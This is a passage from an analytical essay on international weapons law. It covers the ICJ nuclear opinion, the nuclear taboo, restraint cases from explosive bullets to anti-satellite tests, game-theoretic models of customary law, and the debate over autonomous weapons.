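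Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, took the opposite view. He wrote in the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* that fifty years of state practice "does not debar, and to that extent supports", the legality of nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. His argument is stronger against a ban than for a right, and he himself joined the unanimous finding that neither custom nor treaty specifically authorises nuclear weapons.

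The exception for self-defence is also unclear. In its reasoning, the International Court of Justice referred to a state defending its own survival, but its formal conclusion refers only to the survival of "a State", so it is uncertain whether a nuclear power could rely on the exception to save an ally. The judges did not explain how near to destruction a state must be, or who decides.

The judges also left open whether a small nuclear weapon could ever be used lawfully. Britain had given as examples an attack on warships on the high seas and one on troops in a thinly populated area, either of which might kill few civilians. The judges said they could not determine whether Britain was right, because no state had specified the precise circumstances that would justify such an attack or shown that it would not escalate into a much larger nuclear exchange.

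An advisory opinion does not bind states, but a government that wants to use a nuclear weapon would find this one hard to ignore, because the nuclear powers before the Court had agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. The judges also all agreed that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known historical case that moral restraint helps explain the non-use of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she argued that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, for example, so fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy does not explain why the United States held back in those wars.

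Tannenwald's 2007 book of the same name compares four times American leaders considered using the bomb: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. She argues that a taboo developed after 1945 and repeatedly dissuaded leaders from using the bomb. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, she credits the taboo to anti-nuclear movements, non-nuclear states, the United Nations and the eventual nuclear stalemate between the superpowers.

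Tannenwald acknowledges in a later article that rationalist scholars, who explain conduct by interests, could also accept that a taboo exists. They would argue that a convention against using nuclear weapons makes sense for everyone because the weapons are uniquely destructive and no defence against them is possible. That explanation brings the taboo closer to prudence. Even on Tannenwald's own account, a leader may refuse to use the bomb out of revulsion without believing that the law forbids it. Records of presidents' moral doubts would support her history, but they would prove opinio juris only if the doubts were also about the law.

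Survey experiments have challenged the idea that Americans share the nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave members of the public hypothetical scenarios that varied how useful a nuclear strike would be compared with a conventional one. Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply when it was more likely to destroy an important target. People who opposed it mostly feared a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is a prudent reason for restraint rather than a belief in a legal duty.

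For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. Respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or launch a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill about 100,000 civilians. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, they report that 56 per cent preferred the nuclear attack. In another group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional air strike that would kill the same number of civilians. The 11-point difference suggests that some people are particularly averse to nuclear weapons. The results also show that many respondents were willing to kill civilians by either means, which the law of armed conflict forbids.

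*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger follow-up that randomly assigned 2,957 American adults to fourteen versions of the Iran scenario. In most versions the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans, and in two the summary gave no number. The nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. Opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected American losses rose, and the larger strike had significant support even when only 100 American lives were at stake. Some people who rejected a strike that would kill thousands accepted it as the lesser evil when the alternative was one that would kill millions.

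Some people would also support nuclear strikes by countries other than their own. In experiments in the United States and India that a researcher described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents did so. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to weigh the risk that the target would retaliate with them.

These results weaken the claim that the stigma makes nuclear use unthinkable. They do not refute Tannenwald's history, which concerns leaders' decisions, and choosing a nuclear strike in an online survey is much easier than ordering one. Private opinions also do not create customary law. But anyone who cites public revulsion as evidence of a legal ban would first have to show that the revulsion is as strong and widespread as the argument assumes.

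### The ban treaty and later statements

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty, which entered into force on 22 January 2021, bans using, threatening to use and possessing nuclear weapons. It settles the question the judges left open in 1996, but only for the states that join it. More than seventy states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons.

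The treaty could still contribute to custom if states outside it came to follow its rule as a legal obligation. Five nuclear powers have tried to prevent this. On the day of the vote, Britain, France and the United States declared that they would not accept any claim that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed to its development. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in October 2018. If a customary ban forms, the five could cite these statements to claim to be persistent objectors. They could also repeat the American argument of 1995 about the weight of nuclear-armed states' objections.

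Most of the treaty's members never had nuclear weapons, so their non-use is little evidence of why they abstain. South Africa and Kazakhstan are more informative, because South Africa dismantled its own bombs and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. But both did so in the 1990s, long before they joined the treaty. Giving up a weapon is also not in itself evidence that a state thinks the law forbids it.

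Some later statements by nuclear powers seem to be better evidence of a legal duty. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but in the same statement they said that nuclear weapons should deter aggression. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". This is the stronger evidence of a legal view because it appeared in a passage about upholding international law. But the leaders did not say which rule made it inadmissible, and their governments did not abandon deterrence. In November 2024 Russia widened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons to cover some conventional attacks.

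The legal position is therefore much the same as in 1996. More states have now accepted a complete ban by treaty, but the nuclear powers have rejected a ban under customary law more explicitly than before.

### What a restrained state would have to say

A state that wants its restraint to count towards a customary ban has to explain publicly that it is holding back because international law forbids the use of the weapon. A promise such as "We will not use this weapon first" may bind the state that makes it, if it is clear and intended to be binding, while the statement "International law forbids any state to use this weapon first, and we comply with that rule" is evidence of opinio juris. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is about its own conduct, and would count for more if China presented it as a duty that every state already has.

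The state's other conduct must be consistent with its legal claim. Its military manuals and war plans should not provide for the use it calls illegal, and it should protest against that use by friends as well as enemies. Any exception it claims must be part of the rule itself, because a general right to reconsider would suggest that the restraint is only a policy. Other states would then have to adopt the same legal position, including enough of those that have the weapon and could gain from using it.

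Nuclear powers have a strong reason not to call every use of nuclear weapons illegal. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes the threat, and a government undermines its own threat by saying that carrying it out would be illegal.

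## The record of early restraint by leading states

Early restraint occurs when a leading state limits a weapon before many states have used or acquired it. Its supporters hope that other states will copy the example until it becomes law. The nuclear powers, by contrast, have held back from using weapons they already own.

Early restraint established a norm only if four conditions are met. A state that could have acquired the weapon must have held back early, and other states must have followed. The norm must then have survived a real temptation to break it, such as a war or a rival's suspected cheating. It must also now be customary law or part of a treaty that nearly all states have joined.

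By this test, early restraint has helped to establish norms, but a leading state's example has never been enough on its own. The bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in orbit come closest to passing. The ban on blinding lasers may belong with them, although no army has yet had much reason to break it. In all three cases, a treaty followed the early restraint within a few years, and the leading states gave up weapons they did not much want.

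| Restraint | First mover and what it gave up | Did others follow? | Did it survive temptation? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Russia: a new rifle bullet | Yes, most of Europe | Partly | Narrower ban, which the United States disputes as custom |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Russia proposed the ban, but no army relied on such shells | Yes, except the United States | No | Later treaties ban chemical weapons almost everywhere |
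| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States: its stockpile and offensive programme | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated | Partly | Near-universal treaty and custom |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1962–63 | United States, then the Soviet Union: an option neither had used | Yes | Mostly | Treaty that includes all the major space powers |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Sweden proposed the ban, and the United States cancelled a weapon | Yes | Little temptation so far | Treaty with more than 100 parties, probably custom |
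| Nuclear tests, 1991–92 | Soviet Union, then France and the United States: test explosions | Mostly | So far, despite threats to resume | Treaty not in force |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | United States: destroying satellites with missiles in tests | Nearly forty states, but not China, India or Russia | Too early to say | Political pledges and a non-binding resolution |

### Explosive bullets and poison gas

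In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded on soft targets, including people. The government did not want to use this version or want other armies to have it. It invited other states to St Petersburg, where in December 1868 Russia and sixteen others renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that exempted their artillery shells.

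Russia gave up little by renouncing exploding bullets, because an ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action and an exploding one mainly made his wound worse. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration gave the same reason when it condemned arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Many lawyers regard the declaration as the first multilateral treaty on a weapon (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*).

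Aircraft gave states a reason to use the explosive bullets that the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration had banned. In the First World War, British pilots used explosive and incendiary bullets to set fire to German airships, and governments came to accept this use. In the Second World War, German and Soviet snipers fired exploding bullets at soldiers. The Red Cross study of customary law therefore claims only a narrower rule, against shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body. The United States never joined the declaration and disputes even that rule.

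The principle behind the declaration lasted better than the ban. States now accept the prohibition of unnecessary suffering as custom, though Watts shows that they have never agreed on what it forbids. An 1874 draft referred to weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering. The English version of the 1899 Hague rules changed this to weapons "of a nature to cause" it, which led lawyers to argue about whether the designer's intention matters.

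The 1899 conference, which also adopted the temporary ban on bombing from balloons, banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Russia had put the idea on the agenda. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to support it, arguing that people had always called new weapons barbarous and armies had eventually adopted them anyway. Britain stayed out until 1907, but most other powers joined. They gave up almost nothing, because none of them yet relied on gas shells.

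Germany released chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915. It used cylinders rather than shells, so it could argue that it had kept to the wording of the 1899 declaration. Britain replied with gas that September, and both sides soon fired gas shells as well. States had seen little use for such shells when they made the declaration, but the shells became useful once armies were stuck in trenches. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers.

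The Geneva Protocol of 1925 renewed the ban on using poison gas and extended it to bacteriological weapons. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made it largely a ban on first use. Italy still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used gas in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Germany and the Western Allies, who could each retaliate with gas, did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War.

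The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further by banning possession and providing for inspections. More than 190 states have joined, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed that the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria's use of sarin in 2013 shows that the ban can still fail, but Syria denied carrying out the attack and did not claim a right to do so. The modern norm is strong, but little of its strength comes from the restraint of 1899, because it took shape after armies had used gas on a huge scale.

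### Biological weapons

The United States had a large biological weapons programme when President Richard Nixon renounced it on 25 November 1969. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and to limit research to defence, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. No other state had agreed beforehand to do the same.

Nixon's advisers had doubted that biological weapons were much use. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer states to develop, so a world without them suited the United States.

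Other states followed the United States. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, before Nixon acted, but the Soviet Union insisted until 1971 on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but does not provide for inspections.

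The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, secretly expanded its own programme after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Some Soviet officials had assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans were still working in secret. They could not verify the renunciation, so they did not take it as evidence of American restraint.

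President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. His government treated the programme as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which confirms the rule under the Nicaragua test. In 1980, the United States had voiced suspicions about the Sverdlovsk leak, but it stayed in the treaty and did not rebuild its arsenal. The treaty now has more than 185 parties, and the Red Cross study lists the ban on using biological weapons as customary law. The United States has continued to accuse Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. Both deny it.

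The norm therefore held only in part. The Soviet Union, one of the two leading states, violated it for about twenty years. But it did so in secret, and its violations did not lead other states to abandon the ban.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites. That September Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said publicly that his country had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. A year later the Soviet Union said it was ready to agree on a ban. On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this a binding duty.

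Neither superpower lost much by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union did test a missile designed to get around the rule by entering orbit and coming down on its target before completing a full circuit. When the United States revealed these tests in 1967, it said they did not violate the treaty, since the missiles did not complete an orbit or carry nuclear warheads.

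A more serious challenge came in 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied that it intended to put nuclear weapons in space. In April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, arguing that the text should have covered all weapons. The veto was a bad sign for the norm, but Russia did not claim a right to put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

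The Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties, including all the major space powers. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, and experts think it needs updating, according to PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026).

Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The United States resisted a ban for years while its army developed portable lasers that could damage eyes. On 1 September 1995, with negotiations about to open in Vienna, the US Defense Department announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled one of its laser weapons soon afterwards. States adopted the ban on 13 October as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons.

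The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. Armies retained most of the military value of lasers because they kept their laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and lasers that dazzle people temporarily. China, which had advertised a blinding laser for sale in 1995, later joined the protocol.

This is the clearest case of states banning a weapon before armies had used it widely. It is weaker evidence for the power of a leader's example, because Sweden was not a leading producer of the weapon and the United States changed its policy late, under pressure from campaigners and other governments. The US decision mainly removed the most important opponent of the ban.

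### Nuclear test moratoria

The first nuclear test moratorium failed. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, and the United States and Britain joined it that autumn. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the nuclear powers continued testing underground.

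In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped underground tests as well. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Gorbachev halted tests again in October 1991, and this time other states followed. France announced a halt in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed one that autumn. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could rely increasingly on old data and computer simulations.

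France broke its moratorium with six more nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996, then stopped permanently. China held its last test in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested from 2006 to 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*).

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to make the halt permanent. It has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). But it cannot enter into force until nine specific states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

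In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosions or tests of the missiles that carry the weapons (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that resuming tests would "erode decades of restraint" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

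After thirty years, the moratorium on nuclear testing has wide support and very few violations, but it is still hard to prove that the nuclear powers think customary law requires it. They have usually called their halts voluntary, and when they threaten to resume testing if others do, they treat the halts as conditional. "Restraint" therefore describes the legal position fairly well. States that have signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while it awaits entry into force, however, so a test by a signatory would raise a serious legal question.

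### Destructive anti-satellite tests

China destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile in January 2007, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit that could hit other spacecraft. The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, India destroyed one in 2019, and Russia did so in November 2021. On 18 April 2022, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

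The promise required little sacrifice, because a military can still practise by aiming at an empty point in space, which creates no debris. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban would serve every country that wants to operate in space. The United States has more to lose from debris than most countries because it depends heavily on satellites.

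In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to join the United States in promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. The vote was 155 to nine, with nine abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Nearly forty states have made the promise, but only the United States has done so among the four that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile this century. Most of the others that made the promise had no such weapon to test.

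Russia prefers a different promise, not to be the first to place weapons in space. It and its treaty allies reaffirmed that promise in November 2026, according to Sputnik's *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026). They called it a political commitment, which makes it poor evidence of a legal duty. Each side's promise leaves its own main weapons programmes unrestricted. Russia's does not cover its missiles, because they are based on the ground, and the American promise leaves the United States free to develop weapons for use in orbit.

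The American promise has lasted through a change of president, but Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that Congress has never written it into law, so a future administration could drop it more easily. Pressure on the promise is growing, and Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that senior American defence officials now acknowledge a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

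### Example, low value or treaty?

The example set by a leading state is the weakest explanation for the successes. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons during the moratorium Gorbachev began in 1985. In 1983 the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, but the United States still destroyed a satellite in a test in September 1985. The American promise of 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests has not persuaded China, Russia or India to do the same. Leading states have had more effect by dropping their opposition to a ban, as the United States did with blinding lasers. Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons had a similar effect, since it let the United States support the treaty that Britain had already proposed.

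Low military value explains much more of the restraint. Explosive bullets, bombs in orbit and destructive anti-satellite tests did little that a state could not do by other means. This also explains why a leading state was willing to move first. But governments can disagree about a weapon's value, and circumstances can change it. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were of little use, while Soviet planners spent heavily on them. Gas shells seemed dispensable in 1899 but proved useful in 1915.

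The three most successful bans all rest on treaties in force, and the two restraints without one are now the most exposed to a change of policy. A treaty gives every party the same duty and makes it harder for a new president to reverse the policy alone. But the ban on gas shells was also a binding treaty, and it failed within nine months of war. States may also sign treaties mainly about weapons they are already willing to give up, in which case that willingness explains both the treaty and the restraint.

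The cases fit a combination of the last two explanations. A leading state is willing to give up a weapon it values little, and a treaty then protects that decision if the weapon later becomes more attractive. Seven cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributes. All seven also come from the minority of weapons that some government was ready to limit, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a leading state gave up a weapon it badly wanted.

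### Does custom change what states do?

In 1999 the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that customary international law does not affect how states behave, because states that appear to obey it are acting out of self-interest. Their theory would explain these results by self-interest alone.

Goldsmith and Posner described four patterns of state behavior. States may act alike because each benefits whatever the others do (coincidence of interest). A strong state may force a weaker one to comply (coercion). Two states may each hold back because the other could retaliate (cooperation). Or two states may adopt a common practice because both would lose from confusion (coordination). Goldsmith and Posner doubted that large groups of states could sustain cooperation, and they thought none of the four patterns required a sense of legal obligation.

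Both superpowers kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, which looks like a coincidence of interest, since neither had much use for them there. Restraint with poison gas between 1925 and 1945 looks like cooperation between pairs of enemies. Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other when each could retaliate in kind, while Italy and Japan used it on enemies that could not.

*The Customary International Law Game* (2005), by the economist George Norman and the lawyer Joel Trachtman, responds that the sceptical theory is either wrong or true only by definition. If every motive counts as self-interest, and law counts only when it works separately from self-interest, then law can never matter. But a legal rule can affect a state's conduct through its interests, by changing what the state gains or loses from an action.

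Norman and Trachtman start with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of why cooperation is difficult. Two states each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. A state that defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each state does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2 instead of the 3 they would have gotten by cooperating.

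This result depends on the states meeting only once, or a known number of times. Real states deal with each other indefinitely, can talk, and have many other relationships to protect. Under those conditions, future cooperation can be worth more to a state than defecting now.

In the model, whether cooperation lasts depends on eight conditions, including how much a state gains by defecting, how many states are involved, how patient they are, how often and for how long they expect to deal with each other, and how easily they can tell who has cheated. It also matters whether cheating becomes more or less attractive as more states comply. For many weapons it probably becomes more attractive, because a secret arsenal is worth most when everyone else has disarmed. This may help explain why the Soviet programme grew after the Americans destroyed theirs.

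Norman and Trachtman also give opinio juris a practical function. When states propose or accept a rule as law, they show each other what counts as cooperation and connect the rule to the rest of international law, including its remedies. A state that breaches the rule can therefore lose more than the benefits of that one rule.

The reply refutes the claim that custom can never matter, but it doesn't show that custom did matter in any of the seven cases. Norman and Trachtman present their model as a source of predictions to test, and they offer no statistical evidence that custom matters elsewhere. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which hides disputes such as the one between the US Congress and the president over nuclear testing in 1992.

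### When secret use pays

A calculation shows why detection matters. Suppose Norland and a rival state both own a weapon whose effects look like an accident. In each round, each state earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both use the weapon. A state that uses it alone earns 5. Each state values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. This 0.9 is the discount factor, which is higher for more patient states. If either state catches the other using the weapon, restraint ends for good and both earn 1 in every later round.

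If both hold back forever, each gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. Norland would do worse with open use, which would earn it 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Those later rounds are worth 9 today, so the total is 14.

Secret use is more attractive, because Norland keeps earning 5 until its rival finds out. Let *p* be the chance of detection in each round and *V* the total value of cheating. Norland earns 5 now. In the next round, it is either still undetected, with *V* ahead of it, or caught, with a future worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10:

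*V* = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × 10]

Solving for *V* gives (5 + 9*p*) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*p*). With a 10 per cent chance of detection per round, cheating is worth about 31, slightly more than the 30 from holding back. With a 20 per cent chance, it is worth about 24, so Norland does better by holding back. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of detection is one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

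The threshold also depends on how useful the weapon is. If using it alone earned 4 instead of 5, a detection chance of one in eighteen would be enough to deter cheating. If it earned 7, the threshold would rise to two in nine. In the model, therefore, even poor monitoring can protect a ban on a weapon of low value. Impatience raises the threshold. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, it would be one in four, so a government that expects to lose a war soon is much harder to deter.

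The example assumes that states never forgive, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. Norman and Trachtman doubt that the threat never to forgive is always believable, because after a breach all the states would gain by agreeing to start again. But if Norland's rival returned to mutual restraint immediately after catching it, Norland would gain from secret use no matter how likely it was to be caught. Norman and Trachtman suggest a middle course called penance, in which the cheat can restore cooperation only by first complying for a time while the other side does not.

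Other states' response to the Soviet biological programme was mild by this standard. They kept their own promises even after Yeltsin's admission, and did not make Russia accept a period of punishment. This response protected the ban, but it also meant that the Soviet Union had risked little by cheating. Without inspections, it was also unlikely to be caught in any one year.

The test ban has much better monitoring. A worldwide network of sensors would almost certainly detect a large nuclear explosion, but the Arms Control Association accepts that very small ones might escape notice. The United States has accused China of conducting such a test at Lop Nur in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once the treaty enters into force.

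A state can also make detection harder by setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that American researchers imitated this with conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise it. In the example's terms, they were trying to raise *p*. Better detection would also help a complying state, because its rivals would have less reason to suspect it of cheating and resume their own tests.

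## Autonomous weapons: a rule still being argued over

It is hard to know how often armies have used autonomous weapons, because the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person or software chose its target. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether a human must keep control over these weapons. Meanwhile, armies have kept buying weapons with more automatic functions, and some scholars think the routine use of such weapons is setting a standard before diplomats can agree on one.

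### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the Red Cross, campaigners and many governments use similar wording. They add that the US definition covers decades-old weapons, including missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines.

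Narrower definitions exclude nearly everything that armies own. In 2017, British military doctrine reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the government say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, strikes indiscriminately, and learns to do things its makers did not expect. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so China would give up very little by accepting a ban on weapons with all five features.

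The amount of state practice to examine depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Many navies have had such weapons since the 1980s under the American definition, but no state is known to have used any that meet the Chinese one.

Nearly 130 countries agreed on a common definition in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It is close to the American definition but covers only weapons that can attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood argue that it is still too broad, because a system built only to shoot down missiles could fit it, since falling debris can kill people on the ground.

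### How routine use could lower the standard

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in a 2018 article, and at greater length in a 2022 book, that armed forces can change norms without any public debate. They use "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which need not be a legal rule. Diplomats shape these understandings when they argue over a text, but so do the engineers who design a weapon, the officers who train crews to use it, and the crews themselves.

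Air defence is one of the main examples. A missile flying just above the waves may leave a ship's crew about a minute to react, so navies have fitted ships with guns such as the American Phalanx, which can find, track and fire at incoming objects automatically. The crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off, but while it is on they supervise the gun instead of choosing its targets.

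In a 2021 study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts concluded that operators often had too little time, and too little understanding of how the system worked, to question its assessment of a target. They raised similar concerns in 2023 about loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

According to Bode and Huelss, each weapon of this kind makes a small human role seem normal, and that role then becomes the starting point for the next weapon. Governments reinforce the effect when they leave existing systems out of the Geneva talks, because this implies that crews have enough control over those systems.

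Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how small the human role can be. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and then a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the second case in *Army of None* (2018). The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, without an order to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that crews had learned to trust the Patriot's software.

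### Why a habit is not a legal rule

Even if Bode and Huelss are right about how armies behave, a military habit does not become custom without opinio juris. Navies use automatic guns because missiles are fast, which is a practical reason rather than a legal one. A manufacturer's design choices are not state practice unless a state adopts them. Armies also keep much of their weapons' software secret, so other governments have little to react to.

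This objection does not refute Bode and Huelss, because they do not claim that the habit is already law. Their argument still matters to lawyers because some existing rules depend on what armies normally do. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If crews everywhere accept a computer's identification after a few seconds, a court may find it harder to call that careless. The rule would then protect fewer people, even though its wording and legal status stayed the same, as happened with the submarine rules.

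States have clearly accepted only one use of autonomous weapons, defence against missiles. For decades, many navies have openly fitted ships with automatic guns that shoot at missiles over the sea, and hardly any government has objected. This does not imply that states accept drones that pick out people in a town.

### What is known about use in war

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. An army using such weapons may still have a person choose each target. The second Patriot accident is among the few well-documented cases in which a machine attacked without a human decision to fire, and it happened by mistake.

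The best-known claim about an autonomous attack on people comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters the previous year using drones and other weapons. These included the Turkish Kargu-2, which the panel said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode. The manufacturer denied that the drone attacked without an operator choosing the target.

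In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Developers have responded with software that steers a drone over the last few hundred metres after the pilot has picked a target. A human still chooses what to attack, so these drones do not meet the American definition. But in October 2023, the developer of a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that the drone had also attacked targets on its own, on a small scale. Outsiders could not easily check the company's claim.

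Israel's use of AI in Gaza is a separate case, because the software suggested targets and people approved the attacks. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about twenty seconds checking each one. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined every target independently. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but the officers' account, if accurate, still supports Bode and Huelss's argument, because a person formally made each decision while adding very little to it.

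The evidence was not much firmer by late 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say armies have used drones able to strike independently in a few cases, but there has been no widespread rollout. A disputed UN report and a company's claim do not establish a general practice of autonomous attacks on people.

### What governments and the Red Cross want

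The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve them before development begins and again before troops receive them.

The directive is weak evidence that the United States considers human judgment a legal duty, because the department can change its own policy. The Pentagon's law of war manual says the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in weapons. In 2023, the United States also launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but like the UN norms on cyber operations, it is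 not legally binding.

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, even though they are new, and that no new rules are needed. The legal news site Jurist reports that Russia repeated this position in Geneva in November 2026 and cited its 2024 working paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

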